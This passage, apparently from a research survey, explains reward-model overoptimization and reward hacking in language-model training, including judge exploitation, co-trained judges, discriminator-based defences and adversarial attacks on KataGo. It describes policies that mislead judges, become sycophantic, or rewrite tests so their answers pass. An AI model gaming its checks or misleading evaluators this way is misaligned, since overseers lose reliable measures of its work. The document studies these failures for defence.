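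Designers can also look for a reward model's errors without giving foresight to the policy they intend to release. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, do this for learned simulators. In each round, an adversarial policy moves first and looks for behaviour whose value the simulator gets most wrong, and the simulator then learns from those cases. In continuous control tasks, this cut prediction errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Dann and colleagues say the framework also applies to reward hacking in RLHF. The adversary's payoff would be the size of the reward model's error, so it would gain nothing from a high score that was deserved. Measuring that error would still require new human judgements, which a persuasive adversary could also distort.

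## Experiments with a judge that does not change

When the judge is frozen, only the policy and any critic learn, yet researchers still describe this case in adversarial terms. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) calls the policy an "adaptive adversary" of its reward model, although the reward model doesn't change in response to the policy.

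Training against a fixed judge can be called "adversarial" in that the search for high-scoring answers finds ones the judge overrates along with good ones, much as an attacker would. But the judge doesn't adapt to the policy, so the two can't cycle through responses to each other as a generator and discriminator can. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use "adversarial" more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates its judge, and they thought their own models were too weak to do that.

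### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges because measuring what people prefer at every stage of a run would take too many human labels. This "gold" reward model, which came from InstructGPT and had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model, using the gold model at this stage only to measure the result.

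They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but picking winners still shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold reward followed two curves:

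best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the strength of a KL penalty. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the second curve gives:

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 (the peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

The true reward peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero, which is at d = exp(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The second distance is always e (about 2.7) times the first. In the experiments, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as model size increased. In the example, lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the true reward there from 1.8 to 3.1.

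Gao and colleagues trace the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true reward only 2 points above average. The true reward still rises with the score, so noise alone can't explain the decline. They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

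As a way to prevent the decline, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. The policy stopped sooner but reached no higher true reward at a given KL divergence. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one was no better at exploiting the reward model.

### Confirmations and revisions

The curve doesn't depend on a separate judge. Direct alignment methods fit the policy straight to preference pairs and train no reward model, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve describes them too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true reward. Best-of-n sampling can also overoptimize, though it trains no policy. Overoptimization therefore requires only selection by an imperfect standard, not a second network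 or a learning policy.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they couldn't fit a clean law to it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, a policy with a KL budget of K, guided by M comparisons, can gain at most

σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger KL budget doesn't raise this ceiling. The logarithm also makes data a slow remedy. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

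They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than that for the exact formula. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers instead of reinforcement learning. Their largest n, 8,192, corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8.

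A KL budget is also an imprecise guard against overoptimization. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. At similar KL values, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. When these fine-tuned judges gave a score directly, the result matched the 2022 pattern. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their score from the gold judge fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed its fall,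 but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With some of the judges that wrote out their reasoning before scoring, the policies learned to write text that misled both the training judge and the gold judge. The gold judge's score kept rising too, so the problem appeared to be solved until Liu and colleagues read the answers. One of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5. The judge there was GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training.

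The gold-model design can't detect an exploit that works on the gold model as well. Gao and colleagues had warned of this, noting that reward models may resemble one another too closely. Nor could Liu and colleagues have predicted the outcomes from how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge (100 is perfect) | Did the gold judge's score stay high? |
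|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, direct score, with a marking guide | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Yes |

Mathematics avoids the need for a gold model, because each problem has a known answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school word problems. The frozen judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The results for the smaller policy after 150 steps include these, where the second column gives the chance that the judge initially scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one:

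| Judge | Judge's initial skill | Policy's accuracy | Share of solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 |

None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge improved accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point, so the initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curve was missing. As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 0.054 but gave the smaller one no detectable gain. The judge therefore did not cause the smaller policy's failure to improve, but it did cause the collapse to 0.02, since accuracy under the correct reward ended at 0.32.

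*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind; Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) does show an initial rise in accuracy. Its baseline trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy against a frozen, weaker Flash Lite judge. Accuracy on competition-style problems peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept climbing. Rewarding correct answers directly gave a peak of 77%. The two studies are consistent if accuracy rises at first only when the policy can still improve in ways its judge can detect.

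### Hardening the reward model before the run

If the judge's errors cause the trouble, designers can try to remove some of them in advance. Tamber and colleagues did this by showing reward models altered copies of answers that had typos, words swapped using the reward model's own gradients, or an unrelated sentence inserted. They penalized the reward model whenever it scored an altered copy above the original. They combined this with small worst-case changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the network.

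They then ran attack programs that had up to 512 steps to make a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. Against a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, the success rate of gradient-guided word swaps fell from 95% before hardening to 65% after, and the average number of steps rose from 94 to 272. Swaps suggested by another language model still worked 97% of the time.

Tamber and colleagues ran the more relevant test by training Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters against reward models with no, medium or high hardening. Policies trained on hardened reward models tended to drift less from the reference copy, measured in KL per token, and high hardening reduced the drift most. Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to about 1,800 prompts. It preferred the policies trained on hardened reward models in about 46% of comparisons and the policy trained on the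 ordinary one in 39% to 43%, a small but statistically significant advantage. The difference between medium and high hardening was not significant.

Lower drift is weak evidence of less exploitation, because KL divergence doesn't show whether a change was good or bad. The preference result is better evidence, but a language model made the comparisons, and Liu and colleagues' results show that such a judge can share the reward model's weaknesses. The highly hardened reward model predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one but produced better policies. This favours hardening, because it suggests the benefit didn't simply come from a more accurate reward model.

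Hardening gives the reward model an opponent, but only before reinforcement learning begins. That opponent follows attack recipes the designers chose, so the policy may still find errors in the reward model that hardening did not fix. Tamber and colleagues report that no method fully protected against any attack.

### Critics as targets and critics as baselines

A policy that learns by raising a critic's estimate can exploit the critic in the same way. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The errors average zero, but if the policy picks the action with the higher estimate, that estimate is 1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it is 0.5 too high on average.

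*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that, under some basic assumptions, gradient updates have this effect too. The paper also measured the effect on two simulated walking robots, where the critic's estimates clearly exceeded the rewards the policy then earned. The errors can compound because this kind of critic learns partly from its own estimate of the next state's value. If that estimate is too high, it raises the estimate for the action that led to the state, which makes the policy more likely to take that action.

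As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues train two critics and use the lower estimate as the learning target. In the example, if the policy picks an action using the first critic and an independent second critic makes the same kind of errors, the lower estimate averages −0.25 instead of 0.5. They prefer underestimation because the policy avoids actions that the critic underrates, so the error doesn't spread through the policy's updates.

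A critic trained on a fixed set of recorded data is closer to a frozen reward model. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy can exploit the critic's values for unfamiliar actions, because those values are "never corrected by real experience". Their method trains the policy only to imitate the data, then uses the critic to adjust the policy's actions after training. This avoids the instability of training the policy against a critic that is still changing, but it needs a limit on how far the critic can shift those actions.

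Small errors can change the policy a lot when that limit is loose. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves a bound on this change, which grows exponentially with the critic's largest error times the strength of optimization. When a policy is optimal for a score under a KL penalty, an error of up to 0.1 in each action's score can change the odds between two actions by a factor of up to exp(0.2/penalty). That factor is about 1.2 for a penalty of 1 and about 55 for a penalty of 0.05.

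When the critic is only a baseline, its errors cancel on average. Suppose a policy chooses red or blue with equal probability, red earns a reward of 1 and blue earns 0, and the critic predicts 10. The advantages are −9 and −10, so whichever colour the policy tries becomes less likely. But the update against blue is larger, so the average update favours red, by exactly as much as if the critic had predicted 0. The bad prediction makes individual updates noisier but gives the policy nothing to exploit.

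PPO's critic is a pure baseline only at one setting. PPO computes the advantage from a sum of terms of the form

reward + prediction for the next state − prediction for the current state

and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how much weight later terms get. At λ = 1, with no discounting of later rewards, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward minus the current prediction. At λ = 0 only the first term remains, so a token gets credit for leading to a state that the critic overrates, even if the final reward is no better. Intermediate settings leave a smaller opening. The critic does go on learning from actual rewards, which tends to close it.

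GRPO avoids the issue by not using a critic. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attributes its popularity to the cost and difficulty of training accurate critics for language models. In the paper's tests, critics had similar errors at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. GRPO's drawback is that it gives every token in an answer the same credit, so correct steps before a mistake are treated the same as the mistake.

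Their alternative is a critic that writes out its reasoning, then scores the chance of success from 0 to 10. The critic is also given the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to finish the same partial solution correctly. On mathematical benchmarks, this critic produced better policies than either GRPO or an ordinary critic. Shan and colleagues argue that critics resist reward hacking because a baseline doesn't change the objective, but this protects the policy only from the critic's errors. Wang and Liu and colleagues both used GRPO, and their policies still exploited the judge.

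### The main system and its helper

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, offers a general account of when one component will exploit another. It divides an alignment method into a main system, which people will eventually use, and helpers that train or check it. The risk depends on the main system's ability to exploit the helper and on its incentive to do so. Incentive is high when the helper supplies the training signal. The essay gives these ratings, which it describes as subjective:

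| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

"Incentive" need not imply a plan. The essay points out that the adversary may be nothing more than gradient descent.

The experiments support the part about incentive. Policies exploited frozen judges whose scores they were trained to raise. A critic's overestimates also became a target when the policy learned by raising them, but not when the critic served only as a baseline. Whether a network is a target therefore depends on whether its errors enter the policy's objective, not on whether it is a learning agent or a frozen network.

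The evidence about ability is less clear. Gao and colleagues saw almost no difference in how soon their two sizes of policy exploited a given judge, which suggests that the policy's strength is not decisive. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that weakening the judge sped up exploitation, but the cause could be either the judge's own flaws or the wider gap between it and the policy. Wang tried to separate these explanations. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge took about 26 steps to push the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers halfway from its starting value to 100%. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge took about 90 steps, although by Wang's measure this judge had a smaller advantage over its policy. Judges that were more skilled at the start also tended to be exploited less in the end (a correlation of −0.69), but 12 pairings were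 too few to rule out the gap as the cause.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the essay's rating for auditing tools is too low in one respect. The essay argues that a tool used only for checking gives the main system no direct incentive to deceive it. Liu and colleagues used their gold judge, and GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, only to check policies and not to reward them. Both still gave high scores to misleading answers, because the tactics that worked on the training judge also worked on them.

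## Experiments with a judge that keeps learning

A frozen judge can't adapt when a policy finds its errors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, described the usual reward function as a static object facing a potentially powerful agent, and suggested making the reward function an agent too. This second agent could look for situations that the first rated highly but a person would rate low, much as a GAN's discriminator looks for fakes. The proposal required the checking agent to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense". The paper also listed the opposite approach of training a reward function in advance and then freezing it, which keeps the policy from influencing it but also stops it from learning more.

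Since 2025, several groups have tried judges that change while a language model trains. In comparisons with a frozen judge, the policy usually exploited the changing one less. But the changing judges also had an anchor, a source of information about the true objective from outside the game, such as correct answers or human-written text. Some of the benefit came from the anchor alone.

Pfau and Vinyals' comparison of GANs with actor-critic methods helps to sort these systems. A critic isn't trained to penalise real improvements, whereas a GAN's discriminator learns to lower its score for whatever the generator has just started doing. A co-trained judge that learns which answers are correct is like the critic in this respect. A judge that learns to distinguish the policy's answers from someone else's is a discriminator, and it gives even a good answer a lower score if it can identify it as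 the policy's.

### Judges that learn what is correct

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy and a reward model together on mathematics problems. The reward model scores whether the policy's solution is correct, given the problem and the reference answer. A rule-based program called Math-Verify can do the same job, but it is sensitive to format. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, but it rejected another 204 correct ones.

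Cooper keeps correcting the reward model using Math-Verify's acceptances, which are reliable. At each step, GRPO updates the policy on the reward model's scores. The training program then picks one of the policy's solutions that Math-Verify accepted, and another language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. A gradient step on the reward model widens the gap between its scores for the original solution and the rewritten one.

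Hong and colleagues report these average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The frozen reward model failed badly, although it had the reference answer in front of it every time. Around step 120, its average score rose to nearly 1.0 while the policy's accuracy fell. The co-trained model's average score stayed around 0.5. (The five separate scores for the frozen Qwen run average 29.2, not 38.9, so the collapse may have been worse than reported.)

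Co-training scored only about half a point higher than Math-Verify alone, the program that corrected the learned judge. Hong and colleagues attribute the stability to the reward model adapting as the policy changes, so exploits stop working. But the reward model never trained on the policy's own wrong solutions, only on altered copies of its correct ones. A more likely explanation is that both solutions in a pair share the policy's current style, so the reward model learns to ignore style and check the answer. Its accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout, so that benchmark did not reflect whatever made it harder to exploit.

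The method also needs the policy to be right some of the time. If Math-Verify accepts none of the solutions to a problem, the reward model has no pair from that problem to train on.

*RLAC* (2025) addresses tasks with too many requirements to check one by one. An eight-sentence biography by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model contains about 34 factual claims, and checking them all against Wikipedia takes a lot of work. In *RLAC*, a second language model reads the biography and names one claim that is probably false, and an external validator checks only that claim. The second model gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false, the writer gets 1 if it is true, and the other model gets 0. *RLAC* calls the second model a critic, but "fault-finder" is a clearer name because this model doesn't predict rewards as the critics described earlier do.

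A biography is entirely correct only if its least reliable claim is correct. A perfect fault-finder would always pick a false claim if there was one, so checking that one claim would show whether the whole biography was correct. A fault-finder that picked at random would catch one false claim among 34 only 3% of the time. The writer's reward is therefore less informative when the fault-finder is less skilled. Early in training, when the fault-finder was still weak, the share of correct claims dipped from 0.653 to 0.641.

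That share eventually reached 0.889, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every claim and 0.723 for training on a fixed reward model. *RLAC* used 77,000 checks, while the exhaustive method used 439,000. In programming, where the fault-finder proposes a test case that might break the code, *RLAC* raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran about 40 times as many tests reached 55.9.

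### Judges that compare the policy with a model author

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains small "student" models to imitate a "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, using only the text of its answers. The method, Generative Adversarial Distillation, uses the student as the policy and trains a discriminator to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The discriminator has the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model, with the teacher's answer always marked as preferred. GRPO trains the student to raise the score the discriminator gives its answers. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, but the two don't share weights after that.

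GPT-4o rated the models' answers to 500 test prompts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and 52.1 after training with the discriminator. The teacher scored 51.7. Human raters also preferred the discriminator-trained students more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

Chi and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They trained it for two epochs (passes through the data) on a fixed student's answers, then froze it and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher's averaged 329. The co-trained discriminator showed no such failure over thousands of steps. Excessive length works poorly against a discriminator that keeps learning, because once long answers become typical of the student, the discriminator can learn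 to identify them by their length.

The 14-billion-parameter student's answers still averaged 439 tokens, a third more than the teacher's. For each model, Chi and colleagues reported the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. That selection may have hidden some exploitation that the discriminator didn't prevent.

The teacher's answers define success here, so the discriminator does not discourage the student from copying the teacher's mistakes. It would equally help a student imitate a bad teacher.

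*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a discriminator with a verifier. Its method, VARL, multiplies the verifier's score, 0 or 1, by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from a set of demonstrations. An answer therefore has to both pass the verifier and resemble the demonstrations.

Their test of reward hacking used an arithmetic puzzle with a deliberately weak verifier. The model receives three or four numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. It returns two files, a solution and the test that checks it. The verifier runs whatever test the model returns, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and a tenth of them cheated this way.

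When Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the verifier alone, it cheated more than 96% of the time at all three KL settings they used. With the discriminator added, it cheated 1% of the time and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a run with a test the model couldn't alter. Training on the discriminator alone led to little cheating but didn't improve accuracy much.

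Cheating did rise briefly around step 30 of the VARL run before falling back. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator treated it as a sign that the model had written the answer. The formula for an ideal discriminator supports this:

D = share among demonstrations / (share among demonstrations + share among the policy's answers)

As a simplified calculation, suppose the discriminator notices only whether an answer cheats, and that 10% of demonstrations do:

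| Share of the policy's answers that cheat | D for a cheating answer | D for an honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

This discriminator discourages cheating only while cheating is more common in the policy's answers than in the demonstrations. When fewer than 10% of the policy's answers cheat, the discriminator encourages cheating. VARL's actual cheating rate was 1%, which is better than the calculation predicts, perhaps because the real discriminator could tell the model's way of cheating from o4-mini's. If the demonstrations contained more cheating, the discriminator would do less to prevent it. Damani and colleagues likewise say that the discriminator helps when the demonstrations contain desirable behaviour, and don't claim that it always prevents hacking.

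Multiplying the two rewards, rather than adding them, also matters. Suppose cheating always succeeds, honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and D is 0.1 for cheating and 0.9 for honest answers. Multiplying the rewards gives an average of 0.1 for cheating and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for honest attempts. Adding them gives 1.1 for both. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for fixing bugs in code, but substantially worse on the puzzle.

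On the bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the changes about as small as those human programmers made. Training on the verifier alone also gave high accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs. In story writing, where a language model's preference served as the verifier, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

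### Adding rules during the run

A judge can also change without having its parameters trained. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept a reward model frozen and subtracted penalties from its score. Their method, Dynalize, uses a large language model (GLM 5.2) to read 32 of the policy's answers and their reward-model scores every five steps. GLM 5.2 looks for bad habits in the answers that the reward model rewards, and adds at most one new penalty to a list. A smaller language model checks every answer against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward.

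They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to counselling clients and writing stories. The table gives the best score during each run and the average over roughly its last quarter:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone: best, late | With Dynalize: best, late |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval, 1 to 6) | 3.69, 3.39 | 3.92, 3.84 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench, 0 to 100) | 58.9, 56.0 | 62.1, 60.8 |

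The frozen reward model gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties. About 60% of those policies' counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all their stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model directly. They retrained it on its original data plus about 15,000 pairs of answers from the training runs. In each pair, one answer had triggered no penalty and the other had triggered at least one. A new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly through different habits. The original and retrained models had almost the same accuracy on test data (78.5% and 78.6%), so test accuracy was again a poor indicator of how exploitable they were.

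Dynalize's anchor is weaker than a reference answer because it is a language model's judgment of what makes an answer bad. Some of its penalties concern style, such as heavy use of dashes or hedging before an observation, and could discourage good replies. GLM 5.2 also graded both benchmarks, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that GLM 5.2 scores highly. Two other models graded the counselling conversations and found improvements at least as large, so this is less of a concern for that task. The method is also limited to penalizing habits that have already appeared in the policy's answers.

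Only one network learns in a Dynalize run, so counting trained networks would not show that the policy faces a judge that responds to it.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports less exploitation with its method than with a range of other defences. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the rate of sycophancy fell from 67.6% under ordinary PPO to 36.4%, and cheating on programming tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%. The model remained about as useful. Retraining the reward model once on the same adversarial data helped less, with rates of 43.1% and 32.3%.

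### Keeping policy and judge in balance

All these policies take ordinary gradient steps that treat the judge as fixed. They omit the term that leader–follower models include for steering the judge, so stability depends on how designers schedule the updates and choose the data.

Chi and colleagues found that both the student and the discriminator needed a warm-up before adversarial training. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full procedure. Without its own warm-up it scored 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator distinguishing the student's text from the teacher's too easily. Without the discriminator's warm-up it scored 49.0, slightly worse than after ordinary fine-tuning, because the discriminator's feedback wasn't informative enough.

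Damani and colleagues trained only the discriminator for the first 20 steps. After that, they updated it only when its accuracy on the latest answers was below 80%. As in ordinary GANs, the policy learns little from a discriminator that confidently rejects everything it writes. Pfau and Vinyals had noted that both GAN and actor-critic researchers used a similar trick, freezing whichever network becomes too strong.

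These results complicate the condition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the checking agent be more powerful than the agent it checks. When Chi and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator instead of one its own size, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. For a judge, having better information than the policy may matter more than having a larger network. The teacher's answer to the same prompt is one example of such information.

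A judge that trains only on the policy's latest answers can forget how to detect an old exploit, and the policy can then return to it. One remedy is a replay buffer, a store of past outputs that the judge keeps training on. In 2016, replay buffers were standard for critics, but Pfau and Vinyals couldn't make one work for GANs even on simple data. VARL uses two buffers, one with the most recent answers that passed the verifier and the other with a random sample of all such answers so far. The discriminator trains on equal amounts from each.

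Dynalize has no such memory, since it drops a penalty as soon as no sampled answer triggers it. In the story-writing run, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, dropped it, and had to add it again at step 45. This resembles the rotation seen in GANs, although here the policy returned to a recognisable habit rather than to earlier parameter values.

Designers also have to decide what to show the discriminator. VARL's discriminator trains only on answers that pass the verifier, so its training isn't spent on learning to spot wrong ones. When Damani and colleagues showed the discriminator full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy alternated between longer and shorter stories. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. They write that such engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

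### Does the judge's learning help, or its information?

*RLAC* comes closest to separating the two. It repeated the biography experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, once with a frozen fault-finder and once with a validator that gave random marks:

| Fault-finder | Validator | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
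| Learning | Random | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen | Real | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Learning | Real | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

A judge that kept learning but had no real information was useless. A fault-finder with real information removed most of the false claims even when it was frozen, though partly because the writer learned to make fewer claims. When the fault-finder kept learning instead, the writer made almost four more correct claims per biography and only one more false one.

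The frozen fault-finder also became less useful during training, because the writer learned to avoid the errors it looked for. Eventually about 81% of the claims it flagged were true, compared with about 60% for the fault-finder that kept learning. In the programming experiment, the share of a frozen fault-finder's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for the one that kept learning stayed above 39%.

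In Cooper, the outside information explains nearly all of the gain over the starting model, since Math-Verify achieved almost the same accuracy without a learned judge. Co-training mainly made a learned judge safe to use. That would be more valuable on tasks where no rule can supply the whole reward, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such a rule.

A judge that doesn't learn during the run can also use outside information. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained a reward model in advance to compare answers with a reference. Training against it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Cooper's frozen reward model also saw reference answers, but the policy trained against it collapsed, so references don't always prevent collapse. Dou and colleagues'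 model had first learned to distinguish the outputs of many different language models, which may have made it harder to exploit, but neither experiment tests this. Beigi and colleagues' added judge was also frozen while the final policy trained, so a judge that has learned enough beforehand may not need to keep learning.

It is harder to tell how much the judge's changes contributed in VARL and Dynalize, because Damani and colleagues don't report a run with a frozen discriminator, and Baldo and colleagues don't report one that applied the full list of penalties from the start. Their failed attempt to repair the reward model does suggest that knowing about old exploits isn't enough to prevent new ones.

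The best evidence that a judge's learning matters in itself comes from Chi and colleagues. Their frozen and co-trained discriminators both learned from the same kind of teacher answers, and nobody supplied new judgements of quality during the run. The only new data the co-trained discriminator received was the student's latest answers, which needed no human labels because their source was already known. Knowing the source is enough when the goal is imitation, but it doesn't establish whether an answer is true or useful. When that is the goal, a judge that keeps learning needs a continuing supply of reliable marks.

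## Experiments with self-play

Board games provide a reliable score for every attempt, which a learning judge otherwise has to get from outside. The rules of chess or Go determine the result of each finished game, and no style of play can change how they score it. Because these games are zero-sum, the opponent is adversarial by design and gains from every mistake the policy makes. Self-play should therefore find and remove a policy's weaknesses more easily in these games than anywhere else.

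Even in Go, a policy can learn to exploit a weak opponent without learning to play well. Go programs show this failure in isolation because the rules of Go leave so little to exploit. Self-play between language models adds two other failures. A player can exploit the scoring rule, for example by setting tasks that score well but teach nothing. It can also adapt to an opponent that has since changed.

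### Cycles in rock–paper–scissors

Suppose a program learns rock–paper–scissors by training each new version to beat the previous one. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, so it would have passed AlphaGo Zero's test for replacing its best network, yet version 4 is identical to version 1. This cycle is the discrete counterpart of the circling that gradient steps produce.

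Beating the latest version is good evidence of progress only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats B also beats everyone B can beat. Rock–paper–scissors has no best move, and the only safe strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Self-play can approach this strategy if each new version trains against the whole history of past play instead of only the latest version.

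Researchers had two reasons to expect fewer cycles in Go. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this expectation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

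### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an adversary trained to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, which let it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without tree search, although its training took only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then programmed KataGo not to pass early and trained another adversary. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until the adversary is about to capture it. This adversary won 95.7% of games when the defended KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, more than KataGo needs to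 outplay the best humans. It won 72% of games against the undefended version using 10 million steps per move.

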